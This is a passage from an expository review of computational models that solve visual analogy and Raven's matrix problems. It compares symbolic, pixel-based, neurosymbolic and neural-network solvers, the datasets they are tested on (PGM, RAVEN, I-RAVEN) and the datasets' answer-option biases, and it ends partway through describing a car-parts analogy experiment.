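The program solved 56 of the 60 problems, which put it at the 75th percentile of American adults by 1993 norms. Scores on the test tend to rise over time, so the percentile would probably be lower against newer norms. For 43 of the 56, the program worked out a description of the answer before considering the options, and for nine it tried out the options. It solved the other four, all from Set A, with a separate method that scans the pixels for a repeating texture and doesn't use relations.

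Lovett and Forbus also tested 42 students at Northwestern University on the 36 problems of Sets C to E, and excluded two students with very low scores. The other 40 averaged 30.0 correct, which corresponds to a score of about 54 on the whole test. The program failed on D11, D12, E11 and E12, which were among the five hardest problems for the students. D11 and D12 depend on features such as the number of objects in a group, which the program doesn't search for. In E11, regrouping edges would have worked, but the program didn't detect the cue to regroup them. E12 requires counting the loops outside a shape and subtracting those inside.

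To find out what makes the other problems hard, Lovett and Forbus disabled the program's abilities one at a time and noted which problems it could no longer solve. They then used these requirements to predict how hard each problem was for people, according to the published norms. Four factors made problems harder:

- comparing the first cell of a row with the last, as well as neighbouring cells
- regrouping of a kind that prevents the program from working out the answer in advance
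- having more than two changing elements to keep track of
- treating objects separately from the cells they appear in

Together these factors explained 67% of the variation in difficulty across 31 problems. They also explained 73% of the variation in the time the students took to answer correctly, measured on a logarithmic scale. The times add little evidence, because students generally took longer on the problems they got wrong more often (the correlation between accuracy and time was −0.89). Lovett and Forbus reached the four factors after trying two other combinations, which explained 48% and 63%, on the same 31 problems, so a new set of problems would be a stricter test.

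They had left C12 out of this analysis because the program solved it by its default method, while people found it one of the hardest. In C12 an object grows longer along each row, and it overlaps another object only in the correct answer. The program's predicted answer had no overlap, so the correct option was the best match but not a perfect one. People may reject that option because nothing in the grid overlaps. The program also doesn't predict which wrong answers people choose. People who are stuck often guess, for instance by copying a neighbouring cell, and the program has no guessing strategy.

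### Solving the test with no list of relations

A program can also solve many of these problems without describing them. In *A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Kunda, McGreggor and Goel (2013) scanned the printed test, straightened the scans by hand, cut them into cells, removed faint grey marks and gave the resulting images to their program. They did not outline any objects.

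For a two-by-two problem, the program takes the first two cells of the top row and looks for a way to turn one image into the other. It tries eight rotations and reflections, shifting the result to every possible position, and measures the overlap as

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_p \min(A_p, B_p)}{\sum_p \max(A_p, B_p)},$$

where $A_p$ and $B_p$ are the darkness of the two images at pixel $p$, from 0 for white to 1 for black. Identical images score 1. Any pixels that still differ become something to add or subtract. The program does the same for the first column, keeps the transformation that fits best, applies it to the remaining cell and chooses the option most like the result. In one worked example, the best transformation was a left-right reflection, with a similarity of 0.697, and the chosen answer had a similarity of only 0.503 to the prediction. Scanned figures that look identical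 often differ a good deal in their pixels. For three-by-three problems, the program can also combine two cells to get a third, using five operations such as keeping everything that appears in either cell or only what appears in both.

Kunda and colleagues tried three configurations. The first used the measure above, the second used squared differences between pixels, and the third used the same measure as the first but averaged the fit over all complete rows or columns.

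| Program | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovett and Forbus | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 56 |
| Kunda and colleagues, overlap | 12 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 35 |
| Kunda and colleagues, squared differences | 11 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 33 |
| Kunda and colleagues, averaged overlap | 12 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 38 |

A score of 38 is the median for 11-year-olds. But a person whose total is in the mid-30s usually solves six or seven problems in Set D, whereas the program solved one. Nearly all the Set D problems either rearrange the same figures from row to row or have two parts in each cell that follow different rules. A program that applies one transformation to every pixel in a cell can't handle the two parts separately. Lovett and Forbus's program can, but for these problems a person has already drawn the parts as separate shapes.

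Kunda and colleagues object to redrawing on principle, because people taking the test don't get a cleaned-up version. They also show that it can change the result. They drew a problem in which the second figure could be either a rotation or a reflection of the first. When they made the second figure by rotating the first, their program scored rotation slightly higher (0.884 to 0.881). When they made it by reflecting the first, reflection scored higher (0.825 to 0.818). Only one of these versions led the program to the right answer. A program that works from qualitative descriptions would be less sensitive to differences this small, but more sensitive to whether a square with an X inside is treated as one object or two.

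A later version of the image-transforming program did much better. Yang, McGreggor and Kunda (2020), in *Not quite any way you slice it*, report that one configuration solved 57 of the 60 problems, one more than Lovett and Forbus's program. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that the solver had a list of relations. But changing only how the program combined its evidence moved the score between 13 and 57, so the top score may be partly a result of choosing the configuration on the test itself.

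Lovett and Forbus doubt that people search exhaustively through pixel transformations, and their main evidence for their own account is that it matches how hard people find the problems. Kunda and colleagues offer their program as a complement, because studies of brain activity and of people talking aloud as they solve problems suggest that people use both visual and verbal strategies.

### Learning to read the attributes

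Other solvers use a neural network for the part that Lovett and Forbus did by hand. In *neurosymbolic* solvers, as *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) describes them, a neural network estimates the attributes of each cell and a separate component applies fixed rules to the estimates. The survey describes this as only a small step beyond earlier programs that matched rules to hand-coded input, but as a natural dividing line, because the network has to learn from data.

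*Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a solver called PrAE. A window slides across each cell, and at every position a convolutional network estimates the probability that an object is there and the probabilities of its type, size and colour. The solver combines these into probabilities for the whole cell, such as a 90% chance that it contains one object.

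For each attribute, the solver then asks how well each rule on its list explains the eight visible cells. It considers every combination of values that would satisfy the rule and adds up their probabilities:

$$P(r) \propto \sum_{S \in \text{valid}(r)} \; \prod_{i=1}^{8} P(s_i = S_i).$$

Here $S$ assigns one value to each of the eight cells, valid$(r)$ is the set of assignments that obey rule $r$, and $P(s_i = S_i)$ is the network's probability that cell $i$ has the assigned value.

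Suppose the most probable rule for the number of objects is addition, so that the third cell of a row has as many objects as the first two together. In the bottom row, the network gives the first cell a 90% chance of one object and a 10% chance of two, and the second cell an 80% chance of three and a 20% chance of two. The missing cell then has four objects with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74,$$

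three with probability 0.18 and five with probability 0.08. After doing this for every attribute, the solver picks the option whose estimated attributes differ least from the prediction. A slightly wrong reading of a cell lowers the right rule's score without ruling it out, whereas a program that had to commit to one value might lose the rule altogether.

Zhang and colleagues trained the whole system together on the right answer to each problem and the name of the rule behind each attribute, without labels for type, size or colour. The problems came from RAVEN and I-RAVEN, two large collections of computer-generated matrices with seven layouts. The researchers trained it on one layout, in which each cell is a two-by-two grid of positions, and tested it on all seven. PrAE averaged 65.0% on RAVEN and 77.0% on I-RAVEN, where guessing gives 12.5%. The best networks without separate reasoning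 reached 53.0% on RAVEN and 29.1% on I-RAVEN. People averaged 84.4%.

The averages combine very different scores on different layouts. On RAVEN, PrAE scored about 90% when a cell had two shapes side by side or one above the other. It scored 48% and 43% on the two layouts with shapes inside other shapes, which look unlike anything in training when seen through the window. On cells with a three-by-three grid of positions it scored 29%, because small uncertainties multiply. If the network had a 95% chance of reading each object correctly, it would read all four of four objects correctly 81% of the time, but all nine of nine only 63%.

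Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, handle role binding without the timing that LISA uses. They give each attribute value a random list of 512 entries, each +1 or −1. To represent a red square, they multiply the lists for *red* and *square* entry by entry, and to represent a scene, they add the lists for its objects. The sum for a red square and a blue triangle is similar to the list for each of those objects but not to the list for a red triangle, so the sum preserves which colour belongs to which shape. A single convolutional network learns to turn the pixels of a cell into such a sum. The solver scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN, and its reasoning ran about a hundred times faster than an exhaustive search through the rules.

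The multiplication makes the list for a red square no more like the list for a red triangle than like any other, so learning about red triangles helps the network little with red squares. The network could not recognise combinations of attribute values that Hersche and colleagues had kept out of training. With a modified encoding, it got up to 72% of them right. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its network read 99.99% of RAVEN cells correctly after training on attribute labels, but it struggled with new combinations until similar values had similar codes.

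New rules are a separate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PrAE has to know the possible rules beforehand, and Hersche and colleagues had to choose suitable operations for each rule. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) presents a solver that learns the form of the rules from examples. These solvers still use a fixed list of attributes, so they could not represent the number of loops in a shape, which problem E12 depends on. PrAE also has trouble with lines and corners, which Lovett and Forbus's program can use when whole shapes fail to match.

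Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested how much imperfect perception affects reasoning. They gave solvers the attributes of each cell as text instead of images, and imitated the faults of a vision system in two ways. They added up to ten random attributes that had nothing to do with the answer, and they replaced each value with probabilities, putting more than half on the true value and the rest on its two neighbours. They also lengthened the rows from three cells to ten and allowed attributes to have up to 1,000 values. They compared ARLC, a neurosymbolic solver, with two language models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

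| Input | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | ARLC (best of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original I-RAVEN | 86.6% | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| Longer rows, more values | 81.0% | 82.8% | 98.3% |
| … with ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| … with uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% | 85.3% |
| … with both | 17.0% | 23.2% | 88.0% |

Each fault alone lowered the language models' scores moderately, but the two together brought them close to chance. Giving o3-mini more room to reason raised its score on the hardest version only to 31.0%. ARLC averaged 82.9% on that version over five runs. To handle irrelevant attributes, Camposampiero and colleagues made ARLC give less weight to any attribute that no rule fits clearly.

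These language models are no longer current, and unlike ARLC, they were not built for matrices of this kind. Camposampiero and colleagues also note that writing out all the probabilities made the prompts much longer, which may itself have hurt the language models' performance. A real vision system would spread probability over more than three values and make other kinds of error, such as merging two shapes into one.

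## Neural networks trained on analogy problems from pixels

PrAE and the other neurosymbolic solvers learn to estimate attributes from pixels, but people choose the attributes and usually the rules. A network trained end to end is given neither, so it must learn any relations it uses. If the problems allow a shortcut, it may not use relations at all.

In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) showed how much a neural network's ability to make analogies depends on the problems it is trained on. Their networks were very small by current standards, but the experiments are still useful because they kept the network the same and changed only the wrong answer choices in its training questions.

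### The task and the network

Each question has a source row of three panels, a target row of two panels and a gap, and four candidates to fill it. The source row follows one of four relations. Under OR, the third panel contains everything in either of the first two. Under AND, it contains only what appears in both, and under XOR, only what appears in exactly one. In a progression, a value rises from panel to panel.

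A relation can apply to any of seven *domains*: the type or colour of the lines, and the type, colour, size, number or position of the shapes. The target row follows the same relation as the source row, often in a different domain. For example, if the number of shapes increases along the source row, the right answer might be the panel that makes the lines get steadily darker along the target row. Each domain has ten possible values, and properties that don't matter to a question can vary freely, which allows about ten million different questions. Hill and colleagues generated 600,000 for training and 100,000 for each test set.

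A convolutional network with four layers turns each panel of 80 by 80 pixels into an embedding. A *recurrent network*, which processes a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state, then takes in six embeddings: the three source panels, the two target panels and one candidate. Its final state, a list of 64 numbers, is used to compute a single score. The network scores each candidate this way and chooses the one with the highest score. No part of the network represents objects, roles or correspondences. Perception and comparison are trained together, as Chalmers, French and Hofstadter advocated, but the idea behind the incorrect candidates came from structure-mapping theory.

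### One question, two sets of wrong answers

Suppose the three panels of the source row show a circle and a triangle, a triangle and a square, and a circle and a square. The relation is XOR on shape type, because the third panel contains only the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two. The first two panels of the target row have lines at grey levels 2 and 4, then at levels 4 and 6, so the right answer is a panel with lines at levels 2 and 6.

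In ordinary training, the wrong answers use random values from the target domain. In the method that Hill and colleagues call *learning analogies by contrasting*, each wrong answer completes the target row by a different relation:

| Option | Ordinary training | Contrasting training |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| B | 1 and 9 | 2, 4 and 6 (OR) |
| C | 3, 7 and 10 | 4 (AND) |
| D | 5 | 6 and 8 (progression) |

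Someone who couldn't see the source row could still solve the ordinary version, because option A is the only one that any of the four relations would produce. In the contrasting version, each option fits the target row under some relation, so a solver needs the source row to pick the right one.

Networks do learn the shortcut of solving analogy problems without using the source row. Hill and colleagues trained a network that never received that row. It reached 97% accuracy with ordinary wrong answers and 32% with contrasting ones, where guessing would give 25%.

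### What contrasting changed

Hill and colleagues then tested networks on questions that differed from the training questions in a controlled way. In one test they had withheld seven of the 49 pairings of a source domain with a target domain, so the network had met both domains but had never carried a relation from one to the other. In another they had withheld a whole domain, either line type or shape colour. For interpolation they withheld every other value in each domain, and for extrapolation the upper five of the ten. These are the scores on test questions with contrasting options:

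| What was new in the test | Contrasting training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of domains | 83% | 58% |
| A whole domain | about 80% | about 60% |
| Interpolated values | 93% | 45% |
| Extrapolated values | 62% | 43% |

The paper reports some of these figures inconsistently. Its appendix gives 87% and 48% for the new pairings. In the main text, the 62% is for a network trained on a mixture of both kinds of question, but in the appendix it is for contrasting training alone, and the mixture gets 56%. In both versions, contrasting helps in every test, and extrapolation is the weakest result.

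Training by contrasting also lowered scores on interpolated questions with ordinary options, where the network scored 65%, compared with 89% for the one trained ordinarily. These questions should be easier for a solver that has worked out the relation, since the wrong answers don't fit any relation. The lower score suggests that the network had learned to tell four kinds of completion apart rather than to work out what the missing panel must contain. Training on a mix of both kinds of question removed most of the problem, and the network scored 89% on contrasting options and 87% on ordinary ones.

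### Data or architecture?

Hill and colleagues repeated the test on new pairings with other network designs, including ResNet-50, a standard deep convolutional network, and the *Wild Relation Network*, which compares panels two at a time. The test set had equal numbers of ordinary and contrasting questions.

| Network | Contrasting training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent | 90% | 79% |
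| ResNet-50, all panels at once | 82% | 77% |
| ResNet-50, one candidate at a time | 89% | 75% |
| Wild Relation Network | 95% | 72% |

Every design did better with contrasting, by between 5 and 23 points. Hill and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more than an elaborate architecture. The table supports them on the data but shows that architecture matters too. The network designed to compare panels came last after ordinary training and first after contrasting, so its design helped only when the questions required comparison. Its scores after ordinary training also had a standard deviation of 21 points across ten runs, compared with less than 2 after contrasting. All the runs could fit their training questions, but only some had found a solution that generalized.

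To see what the recurrent network had learned, Hill and colleagues examined its internal state just before it received the candidate. After contrasting training, the states formed clusters by relation. The average distance was 5.2 between clusters for different relations and 1.8 between clusters for different domains, on a scale with a maximum of 8. After ordinary training, the distances were 4.4 and 2.0. The difference is modest, given that the distances varied by about 2. Such a state works somewhat like a label for the relation in the source row, but a matching program couldn't use it as a statement of that relation because it doesn't record which things the relation links or in what roles.

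The effect also appears without images. In a symbolic version of the task, each item is a list of numbers, each position in the list is a domain, and the relation is one of six functions, such as the minimum, the sum or the range. If sizes of 3, 7 and 5 go with 3, then intensities of 9, 4 and 6 go with 4. Contrasting options might be 9 (the maximum), 19 (the sum) and 5 (the range). On new pairings of domains, networks scored as follows:

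| How the wrong answers arose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the other functions | 0.89 |
| At random, keeping only those the network scored highest | 0.77 |
| From a second network trained to propose confusing answers | 0.62 |
| At random | 0.25 (chance) |

The most effective method requires knowing how the problems were made, because to write a wrong answer that fits OR, someone must know that OR is one of the relations and be able to compute it. The two automatic methods were meant to remove this requirement. Random sampling with selection did well partly because some of the random answers fit one of the relations. When Hill and colleagues removed those answers, accuracy fell from 77% to 43%. They expected random generation to work poorly for real photographs, for which nobody has a list of the relations. So a person still supplies the set of relations, through the program that draws the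 panels and the choice of wrong answers, even though no one writes down what each panel contains.

### PGM: scores inside and outside the training range

Hill's questions grew out of a larger collection from the same laboratory. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced it as Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. PGM contains 1.42 million matrices in the style of Raven's test, 1.2 million of them for training. To make each matrix, a program picks one to four rules, draws a three-by-three grid that follows them and adds eight answer options. Each of the 29 possible rules combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, such as progression, shape and colour.

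When the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, a plain convolutional network got 33.0% right and ResNet-50 got 42.0%. Guessing gives 12.5%. The Wild Relation Network, which Barrett and colleagues designed for the task, reached 62.6%. It places one option in the gap, turns all nine panels into embeddings, and scores the result as

$$s = f\Big(\sum_{y,z} g(y,z)\Big),$$

where $y$ and $z$ run over the panels and $f$ and $g$ are small networks. Training can make $g$ respond to relations between two panels, but it does not have to. Removing the irrelevant variation from the drawings raised the score to 78.3%.

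PGM also has seven versions in which the test problems contain something that the training problems lack. The table's middle column gives the Wild Relation Network's score on new problems of the kind it trained on. Barrett and colleagues warn that the test sets may differ in difficulty, so scores are best compared within each row.

| What was new in the test | Familiar problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
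| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolated sizes and colours | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Extrapolated sizes and colours | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Any rule about line type | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The network could partly recombine familiar rules, but it scored close to chance when a familiar relation applied to an attribute that had never had a rule in training. When Barrett and colleagues also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each problem, its score rose to 76.9% on familiar problems and from 27.2% to 51.7% on new pairs of attributes. Its extrapolation score did not improve (17.2% before, 15.5% after). The researchers suspect that perception caused this failure, since a network may not register sizes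 or shades outside its training range. It is therefore unclear from the extrapolation score whether the network lacked the rule or failed to extract the values to which the rule applies.

### RAVEN and its flawed options

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RAVEN*, thought that PGM was so large that networks might appear to reason when they had only memorised patterns. Their collection is much smaller, at 70,000 problems, but averages 6.29 rules per problem against PGM's 1.37. The best network, a ResNet with an added module that used labels for the layout of each image, scored 59.56%. A simple search program scored 100%, but it was given each panel as symbols, along with the list of rules, and only had to count how many rules each option satisfied. The problems are therefore easy to solve once a person has supplied the attributes and rules.

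The options had a serious flaw that let a solver find the right answer without looking at the matrix. The program made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and three wrong answers change the shape, two change the size and two change the colour. Of the eight options, five are then triangles, six are large and six are black, so picking the most common shape, size and colour gives the right answer.

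In *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects* (2023), Mondal, Webb and Cohen write that Hu and colleagues discovered this bias in 2021 and showed that a solver could get nearly perfect scores from the options alone. Hu and colleagues corrected the dataset by generating the options in branching steps, and called the new version I-RAVEN. At each step, half of the options keep an attribute's right value and half take a wrong one. For example, combining triangle or square, large or small, and black or white gives eight options in which every value appears four times, so the most common values no longer reveal the answer. A ResNet scored 53.4% on RAVEN in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 40.3% on I-RAVEN in Hu and colleagues' tests.

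PGM's options also contained some clues to the correct answer. To check for this problem, Barrett and colleagues trained a network on only the eight options, without the matrix. It scored 22.4%, nearly twice the rate of guessing. Hill's source-blind network is the same kind of check, and it takes little enough compute that any new set of analogy problems could include one.

A network design that scores well on repaired problems can still do poorly on others. One network built to compare relations between relations reached 98.0% on PGM but 29.8% on I-RAVEN after training on each. A design can apparently suit the matrices made by one generator better than it suits matrices in general.

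### Adding relational structure to the network

Researchers can build part of structure-mapping theory into a network and still train it on the task. In Shekhar and Taylor's (2021) *Neural Structure Mapping for Learning Abstract Visual Analogies*, an encoder trained on several tasks at once first extracts the relation and its components from the pixels of the source. A second network, assembled from modules for particular operations, then applies that relation in the target. Shekhar and Taylor report that the encoder isolates the relation with high accuracy and that the second network can use it. The design follows Gentner's theory by transferring the relation separately from the objects. However, the network still has to learn its relations from matrix problems, so any limits of those problems also limit what it learns.

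*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) presents the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which stores roles separately from fillers. The network processes images one at a time. It stores each image's embedding in one column of a memory and, beside it, a *key* written by a recurrent network called the controller. For each new image, the model compares the embedding with the stored ones and retrieves the keys of those it resembles. The controller receives only these keys and a measure of confidence, not the embeddings.

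In a row with a star, a moon and another star, the third embedding matches the first, so the controller gets back the key it wrote for the first image. A row with a heart, a leaf and another heart returns the same key, so a rule that the controller learns from stars and moons applies to hearts and leaves without further training. The key acts as the role and the embedding as the filler, a separation that LISA achieves by timing.

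Webb and colleagues tested the network with 100 typed characters on four tasks:

- deciding whether two characters are the same
- matching a pair of characters to another pair with the same relation, either "same" or "different"
- finding the missing member of a set of three
- completing a row in the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA

In the hardest version, training used only hundreds of problems, made from the minimum number of characters each task needed, which was two for the same-different task and five for some others. The network still scored at least 95% on all four tasks with characters that were not in its training set. None of the other designs, including a standard transformer, reached this score. All the networks generalised significantly worse without a step that rescales each embedding relative to the others in the same problem.

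These problems presented each character as a separate image, so the objects were already isolated.

### Learning to find the objects

*Slot attention* is one way to isolate objects without labels. The network has a fixed number of *slots*, each a list of numbers that starts out random. Over several rounds, the slots compete for parts of the image, and each slot is updated using the parts assigned to it. The network is trained to reconstruct the image from the slots, and each slot tends to end up describing one object.

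Mondal, Webb and Cohen combined slots with a transformer that scores each option. Apart from a marker for each panel's row and column, their Slot Transformer Scoring Network has nothing designed specifically for relations or for Raven's matrices. It reached 95.7% on I-RAVEN and 98.2% on PGM. On I-RAVEN, a version without slots scored 71.0%, while an otherwise identical version with slots scored 93.4%. When the researchers gave reconstruction too little weight in training, the slots stopped corresponding to objects and accuracy fell to 74.2%. The network scored only 20.4% on PGM's extrapolation problems, which use sizes and shades outside the training range.

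Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, put the two ideas together in a model called OCRA. For every two slots $k$ and $k'$, it computes

$$r_{kk'} = (z_k W_z \cdot z_{k'} W_z)\,W_r + m_k W_m + m_{k'} W_m,$$

where $z$ is the description of an object, $m$ its position, and the $W$s are weights set in training. The product in brackets is a single number that measures how alike the two objects are, on whatever features training has picked out. Everything else about their appearance is lost. The later layers can use the fact that the objects at two places are alike, but not that both are stars.

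This design makes similarity the basic relation. The formula gives the same result if the two objects are swapped, so a relation with an order, such as *above*, has to come from the positions and the transformer that follows. The results on Fleuret and colleagues' 23 problems fit this limitation. After 1,000 training examples per problem, OCRA averaged 90.3% on the problems about sameness, better than the 82.1% of GAMR, an earlier attention-based network. It scored lower than GAMR on the problems about spatial arrangement, at 95.0% to 98.7%.

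OCRA compares every pair of slots and then compares every pair of results. PGM needs up to 16 slots for each of nine panels, or 144 in total, which gives about 20,000 pairs, and OCRA could not train on it even with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) reduced the memory needed by updating one description per slot instead of one per pair. Comparisons between objects' features determine how information passes between slots, but the information starts from the objects' positions. The model similarly separates fillers from roles, and it can track several relations at once.

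They tested it on the four character tasks, this time with all the characters in one display and small random shifts in position. They trained it on only five of the 100 characters.

| Network | Same or different | Matching pairs | Missing member | ABA patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 66.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| Symbol-binding network with slots | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 50.3% |
| OCRA | 88.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
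| Slot Abstractor | 96.4% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first two tasks and 25% on the others. The symbol-binding network had scored at least 95% on isolated characters, but it was at chance on three of the four tasks when slots supplied the characters. Its memory depends on a meaningful sequence of clean embeddings, which a set of slots from a crowded display doesn't provide. Each part of the Slot Abstractor was necessary for at least some tasks. Dividing the image into a grid instead of slots reduced accuracy on pair matching to 49.9%, and merging the descriptions of objects with their positions reduced it to within a fraction of a point of that.

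### How far the built-in structure carries

On PGM the comparison with earlier designs looks like this, with one trained network for each score:

| Network | Familiar problems | Interpolation | Extrapolation | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network (2018) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Slot Transformer (2023) | 98.2% | 78.5% | 20.4% | not tested |
| Slot Abstractor (2024) | 91.5% | 91.6% | 39.3% | 20.4% |

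The Slot Abstractor lost no accuracy on interpolated values. On extrapolation it scored 39.3%, which is still poor but nearly double the best previous score among slot-based networks. It also needed less data. After training on a fifth of the problems (240,000), it scored 71.3% and the Slot Transformer 53.4%. On new rules, however, it was barely ahead of the 2018 network. With rules about shape colour withheld from training, it scored 14.3%, and none of the ten earlier networks that Mondal and colleagues list scored above 16.9%.

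Hill's 2019 network had no built-in relational structure, but it scored 78% when shape colour was a new domain and the options were contrasting. The comparison with PGM is unfair because Hill's questions had four options instead of eight and only one relation each. Still, the result suggests that some of the failure on PGM comes from training problems that a network can solve without separating the relation from the attribute. The 2025 finding that convolutional networks succeeded on same-different problems after meta-learning also supports this explanation. Nobody in these studies trained a Slot Abstractor on PGM matrices with contrasting options, which would test the two remedies together.

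Mondal and colleagues also tested the Slot Abstractor on V-PROM, a set of matrix problems made from photographs, with about 139,000 for training. It scored 67.7%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier network. Here the slots worked on features from a vision network already trained on many photographs, so at least part of the model's ability to pick out objects came from that earlier training.

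### New rules, with people for comparison

Barrett and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people who had learned to apply XOR to line colours could easily apply it to shape colours. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, gave people and networks the same problems. In each problem, the solver sees a row of three panels that follows one rule and picks which of two other rows follows the same rule. Each of the 40 rules pairs a relation with an attribute.

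The networks learned to name 35 of the rules, using rows from a training set of 400,000. Shang and colleagues then tested them on the other five. A network that had learned "constant number" and "OR on shape" might have to recognise "constant shape". Its answer was correct if its embedding of the sample row was closer to the right row's than to the wrong row's, so it didn't have to name the new rule.

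Four designs did better than chance. The best was the Scattering Compositional Learner, which applies one shared module to every attribute. On 130 problems also given to 25 online volunteers, its error rate was 26.8% and theirs was 27.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across 13 pairs of rules, the network's errors correlated with people's errors (0.62) and with how long people took (0.90). The network therefore matched people's average accuracy, but it was trained on a large supply of rows labelled by rule, while the volunteers had no training on the rules.

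Shang and colleagues also explain the networks' errors from the layout of their embeddings. The rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points. For two rules $a$ and $b$, the predicted error is $H(\mathrm{SNR})$, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{d^2 + R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1}{\sqrt{1/D_a + \text{overlap}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the centres of the clouds, in units of the first cloud's radius $R_a$, and $R_b$ is the radius of the second. $D_a$ is roughly the number of directions in which the first cloud spreads, and the overlap measures how far the clouds spread along the line between their centres. A ratio of 0.62, for instance, gives an error of about 27%. The predictions closely matched the errors of all four networks on the withheld rules.

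The Scattering Compositional Learner did well mainly because training moved the clouds further apart. But training also squeezed the clouds for new rules into the few directions that had mattered for the 35 training rules. The network represents an unfamiliar rule using the ones it learned, which works as long as the new rule recombines familiar parts. Shang and colleagues propose a training objective that balances the distance between clouds against the number of directions they occupy, and it produced adequate generalisation with less squeezing.

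## The car-parts experiment: part comparison against trained networks

The networks that learned to solve Raven-style matrices and the programs that match descriptions had each done well on their own kinds of problems. Ichien and colleagues tested both approaches on the same pictures to find out whether analogy comes from practice on many similar problems or from a general method of comparison that works on whatever descriptions vision already provides. A 2021 conference paper reports their first experiment, and the 2023 journal article adds the second.

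The experiment used pictures of cars because almost everyone divides a car into the same parts, such as doors, wheels and bumpers. In many Raven's matrices, a solver has to redescribe the figures before the rows line up, and differences in how well the models did that would have made the comparison harder to interpret. A computer can also draw the same car from any angle, in any colour and under any light.

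### The problems and the people

Each of the 128 problems is a four-term analogy. The first picture shows a whole car, the second a close-up of one region of it, and the third a whole car of a different type. If the first two pictures show a sedan and a close-up of its door and window, and the third shows an SUV, the right answer is a close-up of the SUV's door and window. The three wrong options show a different region of the SUV, the sedan's own door and window, and a different region of the sedan.

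Seventy-nine online volunteers each solved 32 of the problems. They had one practice problem on an unrelated subject (a gas pump powers a lawnmower as a battery powers a flashlight) and got no feedback. The researchers varied the problems in three ways, and each made a modest difference to accuracy:

| What varied | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Direction the two cars face | same: 65% | different: 56% |
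| Region in the close-up | whole parts: 64% | a piece that cuts across parts: 58% |
| The same region in the whole-car picture | visible: 63% | hidden: 59% |

People averaged 61% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 9% to 97%. The similarity of the options may explain why people didn't score higher with such a familiar object. When the right answer showed the SUV's whole door and window, the other picture of the SUV showed a partial view of the same door and window. Someone who always picked the right car but couldn't tell these two pictures apart would score 50%. People's mistakes usually had either the car or the region right, and they very seldom chose the option with both wrong.

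### Two networks that learn from problems

A *Siamese Network* passes two or more inputs through identical copies of one network and compares the resulting embeddings. The design dates from 1993, when researchers used it to verify signatures. *VISALOGY* (2015) applies the design to analogy questions about photographs and trains the network to give similar embeddings to pairs of images whose properties differ in similar ways.

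In the car version, each input consists of an image of a whole car and a close-up. A convolutional network reduces the whole car to a four-by-four grid with 512 numbers in each cell, and the close-up to a single list of 512 numbers. The model appends that list to every cell of the grid, so each cell describes both a region of the car and the close-up. Further layers condense the grid into one list of 512 numbers. Training moves the source pair's list closer to the correct target pair's list, and moves the wrong pairs' lists away until they are at least a fixed distance from the source pair's. The network then answers a problem by choosing the option whose list is closest to the source pair's.

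The *Relation Network*, a relative of the Wild Relation Network that Barrett and colleagues tested on PGM, merges the pictures earlier. It pads the close-up to the size of the whole-car picture and stacks the two, so its first layer receives six colour channels instead of three. It then extracts features from the source pair and from each target pair, joins the source features to those of each target, and estimates the probability that both pairs show the same relation.

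Neither network has a step that computes how a car is related to its part. Each receives the numbers for the whole and the part together, and must learn from training any relation it uses. Ichien and colleagues generated 30,000 analogy problems with random backgrounds, lighting, colours and camera positions. They used 27,000 to train both networks from scratch and kept 3,000 to check them.

### A model that compares parts

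The third solver, the *part-based comparison model*, is never trained on analogies. Its learned component is a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image as background or one of 31 car parts, such as the back left door, and also identifies the type of car. On new images, the network identified the type correctly 99% of the time but outlined the parts less accurately. The area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

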